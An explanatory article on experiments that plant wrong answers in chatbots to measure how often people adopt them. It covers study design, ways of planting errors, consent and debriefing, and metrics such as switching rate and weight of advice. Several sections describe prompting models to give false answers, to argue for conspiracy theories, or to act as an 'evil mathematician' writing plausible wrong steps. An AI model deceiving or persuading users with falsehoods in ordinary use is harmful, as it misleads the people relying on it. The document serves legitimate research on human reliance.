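# Experiments that plant errors in chatbot answers to measure how often people adopt them

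## Why researchers plant wrong answers in a chatbot

Planted-error experiments measure how often people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers. A researcher gives volunteers questions and a chatbot to help answer them, secretly makes some of the chatbot's answers wrong, and counts how many of those wrong answers the volunteers give as their own.

The chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", for example, a model gives "Paris" a high probability. A whole answer is a series of these predictions, and it reads just as smoothly when the training text contained little to support it. This leads to hallucinations, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines as plausible output that is unfaithful to the source or evidence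 it should reflect. A chatbot hallucinates, for example, when it cites a court ruling that no judge made.

In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), the difficulty students reported most often was incorrect or confusing answers. But students can only report errors they notice. To count the ones they miss, a researcher has to know in advance where the errors are, and the easiest way to know is to plant them. In the first experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants who consulted a chatbot about a reasoning puzzle and got a planted wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time, while people with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the same puzzles.

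### One trial from start to finish

That experiment is a good example because it has all the usual parts. A participant sits in a private cubicle at a university laboratory and reads a puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

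The survey page also has a chat window connected to ChatGPT. The participant can ask it anything or ignore it, and choosing to ask is called consultation. An instruction hidden from the participant tells the model which answer to give for this puzzle. On some trials it specifies the correct answer and on others the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. On a wrong-answer trial, a participant who asks about the puzzle reads that the ball costs 10 cents, with a confident line or two of reasoning. That reply is a planted error, a wrong answer that the experimenter arranged rather than one the model made on its own.

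The participant now types a final answer. An answer of 10 cents counts as adopting the planted error. Any other answer counts as an override, even a wrong one such as 7 cents. Each participant works through seven puzzles, and the chatbot's answer to each is randomly set to be right or wrong.

An adopted answer doesn't prove that the chatbot had any influence, because many people say 10 cents without help. So Shaw and Nave assigned 121 of their 359 participants, again at random, to solve the same puzzles without a chatbot, as an unaided baseline. If people with a chatbot do worse than this baseline on the trials where it was wrong, the wrong answers lowered their accuracy, and the size of the gap (the accuracy loss) measures by how much.

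The experimenter explains what the study was really about in a debriefing at the end. Participants aren't told earlier because anyone who knows that some answers are deliberately false will probably check more than usual. This is still deception, and researchers have to handle it as such. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) warned participants in the consent form that the study required some deception and promised a full debriefing. They also used a different order. Participants first answered every question alone and rated their confidence, then discussed some of the questions with the chatbot, then answered those again. This order takes longer, but it lets researchers see whether a particular person changed a particular answer.

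### Why not wait for natural errors?

An ordinary chatbot is right most of the time, so following it is usually sensible. Although using one would be simpler and more honest than planting errors, it would be hard to tell who was checking the answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, treat this as the central obstacle in the field. If a hypothetical chatbot answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, someone who copies every answer without reading it agrees with the chatbot 100 times, while someone who checks everything and never makes a mistake agrees with it 95 times. Only the five wrong answers distinguish the two people, and a short study may not include any.

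Even in a very large number of trials, the errors a chatbot makes naturally don't fall at random. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted questions that a language model would get wrong, and they found them in small visual details of films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They reasoned that few people write such details down, so a model has little to learn from. The same details are hard for people to remember. If participants do badly on these questions, the chatbot may have misled them or they may never have known the answer, and researchers need a comparison group to tell which.

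Natural errors cause a similar problem because they can match the mistakes people make on their own. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the wrong options that models and students pick in multiple-choice questions. When models of every size tested were wrong, they tended to pick the wrong answer that students chose most often. So when a student and a chatbot make the same natural error, the student may well have made it without the chatbot's influence. The comparison doesn't establish whether models and students fail on the same questions.

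Random assignment deals with both problems. If chance decides who gets the right answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle and who gets the wrong one, both groups face the same puzzle and the same tempting wrong answer, 10 cents. Any systematic difference in their final answers has to come from what the chatbot told them. Researchers can also randomize by person instead of by question. For *When LLMs Hallucinate*, they assigned 252 learners to get either no feedback on mathematics problems or feedback that was never wrong, wrong half the time or always wrong.

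Planting also lets researchers control what the error is and where it appears. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* for inserting misinformation that imitates a model's natural mistakes. Planting also keeps a study repeatable. The model in the film experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got the questions wrong, but the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried often got all but one right. A study that depended on a live model's mistakes would stop working with the next release. After their first experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues switched to showing recorded wrong answers.

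The adoption rate in these experiments does not show how often chatbots mislead people in daily life, because the researchers decide how often the chatbot is wrong. It was wrong on about half the trials in Shaw and Nave's experiment and nearly always in the film studies. Estimating how often people are misled also requires knowing how often the chatbot errs in ordinary use. If it errs on 2 questions in 100 and people adopt four out of five errors, they end up with fewer than two wrong answers from the chatbot per 100 questions.

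It is harder to say whether adopting a planted error is unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because their chatbot was usually wrong, deferring to it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. They seem right that the tool was unreliable, but it's less clear that people were unreasonable to trust it, since they had only their experience with other, better chatbots to go on. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record than one's own can be the best policy. Liu and colleagues note that final answers alone don't show whether someone relied on a chatbot for good reasons or complied blindly. Once the baseline has ruled out coincidence, an adopted error does show that the person didn't scrutinize the answer enough to reject it.

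### Relying too much, and too little

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, as when someone reads that the ball costs 10 cents and types 10 cents. Liu and colleagues also cite a stricter definition from earlier work, which requires that the person could have chosen better alone. By that standard, a participant who would have said 10 cents anyway hasn't overrelied. A comparison group can show how common such participants are, but to identify them, the researcher needs each person's answer from before the advice, as in the design of Jones and colleagues.

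The opposite mistake is underreliance, or rejecting advice that is right, as when the chatbot answers 5 cents and the participant sticks with 10. A separate line of research studies this as "algorithm aversion", which Jones and colleagues describe as trusting computers less than would be rational. Underreliance is a reason to have the chatbot give correct answers too. If every reply is wrong, a participant who distrusts all machines gets the same perfect score as one who can tell good answers from bad.

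Automation bias, an older term from research on cockpit and clinical aids, is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. For example, a pilot might act on a false fire warning without looking at the other instruments. Shaw and Nave think chatbots call for a new term, "cognitive surrender", because in their view automation bias covers particular errors, whereas people who surrender to a chatbot stop deliberating altogether. This distinction is hard to test with adoption rates, since a person who thought a little and a person who didn't think at all can both give the chatbot's wrong answer.

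### Who takes part, and on what tasks

Many participants are undergraduates. Jones and colleagues recruited theirs from a psychology subject pool, a group of students who take part in research, and gave them questions on physics, probability and logic. The other large group is crowdworkers, who complete short online studies for pay through platforms such as Prolific. Participants in the film studies came from Prolific and earned a base rate of £0.30 for six questions. At such rates, a participant has little reason to spend ten minutes checking the colour of a uniform.

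Reasoning puzzles are popular because each has one right answer and, usually, one predictable wrong one. Fact-finding tasks are closer to what people do with a chatbot at home. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions that had objectively correct answers, along with replies from a fictional chatbot called "Theta". The researchers prepared the replies beforehand with real AI tools so that they could control which were correct. Liu and colleagues came closer to everyday use by having 77 participants from two universities solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. In such tasks, an error in one reply can surface much later in the finished work, which makes it harder to trace.

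Researchers also plant errors in chatbots used for coursework, where participants are supposed to learn something. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied learners in an open-ended online course environment. According to Stevens News, in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), 177 college students and adult learners worked through introductory statistics with a chatbot that made specific factual errors about the topic, while a comparison group used a chatbot without the errors. Unlike a wrong answer to a film question, which does the participant no harm afterwards, a wrong idea about statistics can also spoil the next problem.

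### Adopting an error, failing to check, failing to detect

Whether a person adopts an error doesn't show whether they checked the answer. A student can look the matter up in a textbook, misread the page and adopt the error because the chatbot seems to be right. Another student never checks the chatbot's answer but avoids the error by working out the ball's price alone and typing the correct answer, 5 cents. A third suspects the reply is wrong and copies it anyway because the deadline is close.

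Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that a reply may be wrong or need checking), verification (comparing it with another source, which a person may attempt without success) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). In the studies they reviewed, nearly all researchers measured reliance. Far fewer measured the other two, and researchers often inferred greater scepticism from a drop in reliance. The film studies have this gap too, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether the participants who rejected the chatbot's answer had looked elsewhere.

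The statistics course shows how a study can measure these things separately. Learners could check the chatbot's answers using an online textbook and search engines. The researchers measured detection with a button under every reply for reporting problems, and used practice problems to measure how the errors affected learners' own answers. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the researchers paid a small bonus for reports, which should make this less common.

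The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, list overtrust, cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains among the reasons learners miss a chatbot's errors. A warning might help a learner who trusts the chatbot too much, but it will do little for one who already has doubts and doesn't know enough statistics to act on them.

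## How the wrong answer is planted

Researchers can get a chatbot to give a wrong answer in several ways, some of which give them more control over what the participant reads. Suppose a study asks what a £200 coat costs after a shop raises its price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The correct answer is £192, because the rise takes the price to £240 and the cut then takes off 20% of that, or £48. The researcher wants the chatbot to answer £200, which is tempting because the two changes seem to cancel out.

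### A hidden instruction to a live model

One way is to give the model a hidden instruction, as Shaw and Nave did for their reasoning puzzles. For the coat question, the instruction would be to answer £200 and explain briefly that the rise and the cut cancel out. Participants can type anything and get a reply, so the experiment feels like ordinary chatbot use.

The researcher controls the answer and the gist of the reasoning, but not the model's exact wording or what the participant asks. Someone who asks the model for 20% of £240 will probably get £48, which reveals the error. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study in which people questioned a live model that was sometimes wrong, describes 40 cases where participants got contradictory information from the model, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. This is good checking, but two people on the same trial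 may not have faced the same error.

The model can also ignore the instruction and give the correct answer, £192. A participant who copies that answer looks as if they overrode a planted error, unless the researcher reads the saved conversation.

### Replies prepared in advance

The researcher can instead put a button marked "Ask the assistant" beside the question. Everyone who presses it reads the same wrong answer, that the coat costs £200 because a 20% rise and a 20% cut cancel out. Marcoccia and colleagues moved to this method after their live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests. They recorded three wrong replies to each film question and showed one at random. Under both methods, people with access to the chatbot said "I don't know" far less often than people without it, so the failed requests hadn't caused that difference.

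Prepared replies let the researcher control every word, but participants can't question them, even if they would normally ask "are you sure?" This may matter a good deal, since Jones and colleagues found that a live conversation was substantially more persuasive than a fixed hint. However, their hint only named an answer without arguing for it, so the lack of arguments could explain the difference as much as the lack of conversation.

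The method fails if participants can type their own questions and the prepared reply doesn't fit them. The statistics chatbot that Stevens News describes was a compromise. Learners could steer the conversation, but the chatbot made preprogrammed errors on particular topics.

### Questions the model gets wrong by itself

The coat question won't work here, because a current model will almost certainly get it right. The researcher has to find questions that the model gets wrong without being told to, such as the ones about film details that Marcoccia and colleagues used, or questions that the model's material doesn't answer. Blanchard and colleagues list a study in which an AI-generated customer profile made up a reply to a question that its data couldn't answer.

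Letting a real chatbot make its own mistakes keeps the errors realistic, but the researcher controls only the question. The model may give one participant a believable wrong answer, the next a silly one and a third the correct one. There is also no natural correct reply to show a comparison group.

### A model that argues for a side

Some researchers have the model defend an assigned position over several messages. Jones and colleagues told their model to be as persuasive as possible and explicitly allowed it to give false information. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about.

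This method fixes the conclusion but lets the model choose the arguments. Costello and colleagues fact-checked the arguments for conspiracies in their first experiment and rated only 26.5% of the claims clearly false. In a later experiment they told the model to use only accurate claims, and it still raised belief by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A participant can therefore reach a false conclusion without accepting a false statement, which makes the planted error hard to locate.

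The share of false claims also depends on the model. Under the same instruction to promote a conspiracy, 40.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, compared with 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Yet Claude raised belief more, by 23.2 points compared with 16.1 for Gemini.

A model may refuse to defend a wrong answer, or defend it badly. Jones and colleagues found that their model had trouble defending some wrong answers coherently.

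### One altered step in a finished answer

The last method changes one line of a correct worked solution. For the coat, the first line gives 20% of £200 as £40, and the second gives the raised price as £240. The researcher changes the third line to "The cut is also 20%, so it is £40 again", and the fourth then gives £200. A participant who skips to the end sees the same wrong answer as with the other methods, but one who reads each line can find exactly where the solution goes wrong.

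Researchers can have a model write the wrong step. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests models rather than people, but its prompt would work in experiments on either. The prompt tells a model that it is "an evil mathematician" and asks for one next step that is wrong but sounds plausible and matches the style of the earlier steps.

This method lets the researcher control both the type of error and its position. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people saw flawed chains of reasoning about images and had the most trouble detecting omissions. That makes sense, because an omission leaves no false line to read, so the reader has to work out that something is missing.

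The researcher can't control whether anyone reads the steps. The alteration can also make the solution inconsistent. If the third line shows £40 but the last line still shows £192, a participant may reject the solution because the figures conflict, without noticing which line is wrong.

### Choices that change the adoption rate

With any of these methods, the researcher has to decide whether to plant a mistake that people often make. £200 is believable, but many participants would have given that answer without the chatbot, just as many people answer 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle. Hardly anyone would arrive at £212 alone, so a participant who gives that answer almost certainly got it from the chatbot, but more people will probably find it odd and reject it. Shaw and Nave chose the common mistake, which makes their comparison group especially important.

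Researchers can test whether a wrong answer is plausible by first asking people the question without any advice. Jones and colleagues did this with 30 two-option questions and 90 undergraduates. The students chose the correct option 47% of the time on average, so the wrong options were believable. Accuracy was only 19% on one question but 88% on another, and people are likely to reject a planted error much more often on the easier question.

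Putting the error in the reasoning as well as the answer gives participants more chances to spot the mistake, but also gives them reasons to believe the answer. Participants who see only an answer, such as "£200", have to solve the problem again to check it.

The share of wrong answers affects what participants learn about the chatbot. Someone who catches one error has good reason to doubt the next answer if half the answers are wrong, but could reasonably treat the error as a fluke if only 1 in 20 is. Studies that plant many errors may therefore find that people adopt wrong answers less often than they would with a mostly reliable chatbot, at least when participants can tell that it has been wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues say they haven't tested whether their result holds for a chatbot that is usually correct.

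Letting participants choose whether to consult the chatbot is more realistic, but the adoption rate then covers only the trials on which they asked. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the trials where it was set to be wrong, and those who asked may have been those who found the puzzle hard. Showing everyone the answer removes this selection. When Marcoccia and colleagues did this, the results hardly changed, probably because participants who had the choice, and no money at stake, had already asked for advice on more than five of the six questions.

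Researchers also have to decide how much to warn participants. Jones and colleagues told theirs that "The advisor may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. Blanchard and colleagues found that such general warnings have weak and mixed effects. Still, a warning could lower adoption somewhat in every condition, and so could a consent form that mentions deception.

### When the model doesn't follow its instruction

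Researchers using a live model need a manipulation check, a test of whether participants received what the design called for. For the coat question, searching the saved conversations for £200 can be enough. When the model argues a side, the check requires judgment. Costello and colleagues had another model decide, from the chatbot's first substantive reply, whether it was arguing for its assigned position.

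When assigned to argue that the conspiracy was true, GPT-4o complied in 97% of conversations in each of the first two experiments. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21.4% and usually argued against the conspiracy, so participants' belief fell by 14 points. A researcher who didn't check whether the model complied might have concluded that people are good at resisting false claims from GPT-5.2, even though it hadn't promoted the conspiracy in most conversations.

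Deleting the conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions can bias the comparison. A model may refuse most often when the claim is especially absurd, so the deletion would leave more believable claims on one side. To address this, Costello and colleagues ran one analysis that kept every participant, whatever the model had done, and another that kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instruction and would also have followed the opposite one.

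Counting all conversations rather than only compliant ones can greatly change a result. Arguments against a conspiracy shifted what people were willing to post on social media about three times as much as arguments for it when the researchers counted only compliant conversations, and 28 times as much when they counted all of them.

Researchers also need to verify automated checks. In the film studies, two of the researchers identified by hand which responses counted as declining to answer. They had planned to check this coding with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped the plan because both models were unreliable at the task.

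### Participants who use their own AI tools

A participant can open another chatbot in a second browser tab. In the comparison group, this raises the supposedly unaided accuracy and makes the planted errors look more harmful than they were. In the group with the planted errors, it makes them look less harmful, because the second chatbot may reveal that the first one is wrong.

Shaw and Nave's laboratory cubicles make it harder for participants to use outside help. Online, they could only restrict people to desktop or laptop computers and tell them not to use it. Jones and colleagues gave a similar instruction, then asked at the end whether participants had broken it and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their compensation. They excluded one of 140 recruits in their first experiment and three of 144 in the second for using outside sources. The true numbers may be higher, since these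 counts rely on people admitting they broke a rule.

Researchers can also look for signs of AI use in the answers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) checked whether participants fell into two groups, one of which answered suspiciously like a language model. This could expose people who paste every question into a chatbot, but probably not someone who looks up one hard question. People and models also share many mistakes, so a similar answer doesn't prove copying.

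The statistics course avoided the problem by letting learners use outside sources. This made checking part of the behaviour being studied, but the results no longer describe what learners do with the chatbot alone.

### Participants who guess the purpose

Participants who suspect planted errors may check the chatbot's answers more than usual, and those who think the researchers want them to use the chatbot may follow it more readily. Mixing correct answers with wrong ones makes the experiment's purpose less obvious, and researchers can ask participants afterwards what they suspected.

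When Jones and colleagues asked about the errors, participants whose advisor had been wrong in the first four conversations rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Many of them evidently suspected a trick by the end, but they had also been told the correct answer after each question, which most planted-error studies don't do.

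Costello and colleagues are less worried. They cite earlier evidence that participants in online experiments rarely act on guesses about the hypothesis. They also point out that arguments for a conspiracy changed people's beliefs but had little effect on what they would post, whereas people trying to please the researchers should have changed both. The second argument is only partly convincing, because someone might give a private rating to please a researcher and still not want to post a conspiracy theory.

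### Models that change or disappear

Natural errors can disappear when models improve, as the film questions showed. The question that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still got wrong was about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Newer models may also refuse hidden instructions or assigned sides, as GPT-5.2 did. Older models get withdrawn, as OpenAI has since done with GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used.

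Recorded replies solve most of this, because later researchers can show participants the same errors. A live conversation can't be repeated this way, but published transcripts let others read the model's replies. Jones and colleagues released theirs, as did Costello and colleagues.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

University ethics boards approved the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Jones and colleagues. In a hidden prompt, Jones and colleagues told their model that the participant had consented to temporary deception and would get a full debriefing.

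A debriefing has to correct the errors as well as admit to them. Jones and colleagues gave each participant a list of all the questions with the correct answers. Costello and colleagues went further, because a false belief about a conspiracy could do more harm than a wrong answer to a physics puzzle. They told participants that the chatbot had misled them, then started a second conversation in which a model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy had risen by 13.6 points, and after the correction it was 5.8 points below its starting level.

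That is encouraging, but the researchers measured it right after telling participants they had been misled, when it was obvious to participants which answer the researchers hoped for. The conversations had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, so the researchers had more than one claim to undo. For the same ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts instead of publishing real ones.

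Debriefing at the end also misses anyone who leaves early. This matters little if the error is about the colour of a football kit, but a student who leaves a statistics lesson halfway through may repeat the planted error in an exam. Researchers who plant errors in coursework therefore need a way to send corrections to people who don't finish.

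## How adoption is measured

Researchers measure adoption in widely different ways. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the outcomes include whether shoppers chose the right car, whether users copied or corrected the AI's text, and how much participants said they relied on the AI. Even researchers who count the same wrong answers can get very different rates, because they divide by different totals.

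### One hundred people, five results

Suppose 100 people answer the question about the £200 coat. The correct price is £192 and the chatbot's planted answer is £200. Everyone first writes down an answer of their own, then decides whether to ask the chatbot, and then gives a final answer. People who don't ask keep their first answer. These are the invented results:

| First answer | People | Didn't ask | Asked | Asked, ended on £200 | Asked, ended on £192 | Asked, ended on another answer |
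|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £192 (correct) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| £200 (same as the chatbot) | 40 | 8 | 32 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Another wrong answer | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 | 48 | 10 | 2 |

At least five measures apply:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate over all wrong-answer trials | Final answers of £200 ÷ everyone | 56 ÷ 100 = 56% |
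| Adoption rate given consultation | Final answers of £200 after asking ÷ people who asked | 48 ÷ 60 = 80% |
| Accuracy loss | Unaided accuracy − accuracy when the chatbot is wrong | 50% − 40% = 10 points |
| Switching rate | People who moved to £200 ÷ people who asked after giving a different first answer | 18 ÷ 28 = 64% |
| Relative self-reliance | People who kept £192 ÷ people who asked after first answering £192 | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |

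A press release could accurately report the same experiment as showing that 80% of users followed the wrong answer or that the chatbot lowered accuracy by 10 points.

The adoption rate over all trials describes what happens when people have access to a chatbot that is wrong. But eight of the 56 people who ended on £200 never asked the chatbot, so they can't have got the answer from it. Not counting them as adopters gives a rate of 48%. The rate also falls when fewer people ask the chatbot, even if those who ask trust it just as much.

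The rate given consultation covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot, who may differ from those who didn't. In the table, 32 of the 40 people who first thought the coat cost £200 asked the chatbot, compared with 20 of the 50 who first had the right price. The people counted in the 80% include 30 who already believed the coat cost £200 before they asked.

### How much accuracy people lose

The accuracy loss in the invented study compares people's final answers with their unaided first answers. After asking the chatbot, twelve people gave up the right price and two found it, so the net loss is 10. This figure leaves out the six people who adopted the planted error of £200 after first giving a different wrong answer, because they had no correct answer to lose.

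These measures can differ widely, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the reasoning puzzles, while people with access to one solved 31.5% on the wrong-answer trials, a loss of 14.3 points. But participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of those trials. If a wrong answer harms only the people who read it, the whole loss comes from that 52.8%, and the loss per consultation is 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points.

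Yet participants followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they read. Why did they lose only 27 points?

The planted answer was the tempting mistake that many people make without help. Per 100 trials in which the chatbot was wrong, participants asked it about 53 times and followed it about 42 times, but they gave only about 14 fewer correct answers than people without a chatbot. So only about a third of the adopted errors replaced a correct answer. In the other cases, the participant would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway, often with the same answer. The 79.8% adoption rate therefore overstates how often the chatbot caused a wrong answer. But a chatbot that confirms a mistake can also make someone more confident in it, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

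The 27-point figure depends on the assumption that having a chatbot doesn't make people less accurate when they don't ask it anything. This could be false, since people might think less carefully when they know help is available. The trials with a correct chatbot answer allow a check. Participants asked on 54.4% of those trials and followed the answer 92.7% of the time, so correct answers after asking account for about 50 points of their 71.0% accuracy. The other 21 points or so must come from the 45.6% of trials on which they didn't ask. Their accuracy on those trials was therefore about 45%, almost the same as the 45.8% for people who had no chatbot.

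Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports the same conclusion. Among participants who got no bonus or feedback, those who used the chatbot at most once solved 41.9% of the puzzles on wrong-answer trials. When participants in the same condition were given a single puzzle without the chatbot, 42.4% solved it. The assumption looks reasonable, but these comparisons can't prove it because people chose whether to consult the chatbot. If better reasoners tend to work alone, their ability could hide a loss of effort. To rule this out, a researcher would have to randomize who consults the chatbot as well as who gets a wrong answer.

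### Who changed their mind

Many researchers record each person's answer before showing them the advice, to see who changes their mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people choose between AI advice and their own judgment, and 20 of them used this design.

The switching rate is a simple measure of adoption. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the number of switches divided by the number of decisions on which the person and the system first disagreed. In the coat example, this is 18 ÷ 28, or 64%. Dividing the same 18 switches by all 60 people who asked gives 30%, so a switching rate is hard to interpret unless the denominator is given.

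Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two separate measures because switching is sometimes the right thing to do:

- Relative self-reliance = correct first answers that people kept after wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers followed by wrong advice
- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

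The second measure, relative AI reliance, needs trials on which the chatbot is right. Suppose the same 100 people also work out the price of a £50 ticket after a 10% cut and then a 10% rise, and the chatbot correctly answers £49.50. Again 60 people ask the chatbot, and 20 of them already had the right answer. All 20 keep it, and 34 of the other 40 switch to the correct one, so relative AI reliance is 34 ÷ 40, or 85%. With relative self-reliance at 40%, these people readily accept good advice but are poor at rejecting bad advice. Someone who copied every answer would score 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance.

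Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures in an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. In the group that got advice without explanations, accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. Accuracy changed little even though people followed some of the advice. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance was 29.6%, so people switched both from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones, and the switches nearly cancelled out.

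In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, and a wrong answer for correct advice 30% of the time. People who switched answers at random in 29% of disagreements would have produced almost the same figures, so the researchers seem too generous in taking the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

Both measures leave out cases where the AI confirms the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if someone answers £200, reads £200 from the chatbot and answers £200 again, we can't tell whether they relied on the chatbot or on themselves. For the coat question, the broader definition of overreliance, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, gives 48 cases. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 12 people who gave up the correct price.

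The stricter count also leaves out the six people who switched from another wrong answer to £200, although they clearly got that answer from the chatbot. This couldn't happen with the hotel reviews, which had only two options, so a wrong first answer always matched wrong advice. For open-ended questions, the switching rate captures such cases better.

### Switching by chance

Some people would change their answer even without advice, especially if they were guessing. In the last conversation of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the model always argued against the participant's first answer to a two-option question that the participant had felt unsure about, so the researchers had to allow for such changes. They estimated the chance of switching without persuasion as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1.

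A participant with confidence c would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2, which falls from one half for someone with no idea (c = 0) to zero for someone who is certain (c = 1). Average confidence was 21%, so about 40% of participants would be expected to switch by chance ((1 − 0.21)/2 = 0.395). The share who switched to the model's answer was 79%, about 39 points above chance.

The formula treats a person who reports 21% confidence as having a firm answer 21% of the time and tossing a coin otherwise. But someone might report low confidence and still give the same answer every time. A group that answered the same questions twice without a conversation would provide a more direct baseline.

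Jones and colleagues' 79% and Shaw and Nave's 79.8% measure different things. Jones and colleagues counted only people who had started with the opposite answer, and the model was arguing for the correct answer in about half the cases. Shaw and Nave counted only wrong answers, but included people who would have made the same mistake on their own.

### How asking for a first answer changes the result

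Recording a first answer can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Someone who has already worked out £192 may be reluctant to give it up, and can compare it with the chatbot's £200, which someone who asks the chatbot straight away can't do. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice, among the methods that have improved how people use AI advice. Asking for an answer first probably has a similar effect.

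If people tend to defend an answer they have already given, studies that ask for a first answer underestimate how often people adopt errors when they go to a chatbot before thinking about the question, as many do at home. The design of Jones and colleagues may reduce this underestimate a little, because participants answered all 30 questions before the first conversation and so weren't defending an answer they had just given. Shaw and Nave avoided the problem by not asking for a first answer. Researchers can measure how much the first answer matters by asking a random half of the participants for one.

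### Moving part of the way

People don't have to accept or reject a number completely. If someone estimates that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, the chatbot says 60,000 and the person settles on 50,000, they have moved halfway. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

In this example, the weight given to the advice is 10,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers were studying reliance on human advice long before AI, in experiments where a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

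The formula fails when the first answer equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. It also gives extreme results when the two are close. A person who goes from 59,000 to 62,000 after reading 60,000 gets a weight of 3. An average weight can also mislead, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. For the coat question, 18 people moved all the way to £200 and 10 didn't move, so the average weight is 0.64, the same as the switching rate. The weight also doesn't depend on the correct answer. If the town really has 50,000 inhabitants, a person who starts at 40,000 and moves halfway towards the chatbot's wrong figure of 60,000 ends up with the right answer.

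Jones and colleagues used changes in people's confidence to measure partial movement between answers. Their scale ran from −100 (complete confidence in the opposite answer) to +100 (complete confidence in the model's). Someone who starts 21% sure of their own answer and ends 76% sure of the model's has moved 97 points, which the researchers halved to 48.5 to compare it with other studies. Measuring confidence can reveal effects that a count of switches misses. An advisor with a perfect record moved confidence significantly more than one that had been right half the time, but the difference in switching wasn't statistically significant.

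Raees and Papangelis point out that most existing measures assume a fixed correct answer and a simple choice to accept or reject the chatbot's answer. These measures don't suit longer work such as a summary or a trip plan, for which a researcher could instead count how many planted errors remain in the finished text.

### Good judgment or general suspicion?

Signal detection theory separates the ability to recognise wrong answers from a distrust of every answer. It treats each answer as either accepted or rejected. Accepting a correct answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm.

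In the invented study, 54 of the 60 people who asked about the ticket ended on the chatbot's correct answer, a hit rate of 90%. For the coat, 48 of 60 ended on its wrong answer, a false alarm rate of 80%. The next step turns each rate into a z-score, its position on a bell curve, where 50% is 0, 80% is 0.84 and 90% is 1.28. Two formulas then give the results:

- Sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44
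- Response bias, c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2 = −1.06

This c is not the c that stands for confidence in the chance baseline. A sensitivity of 0 means people can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, so 0.44 is low. A negative bias means they lean towards accepting answers.

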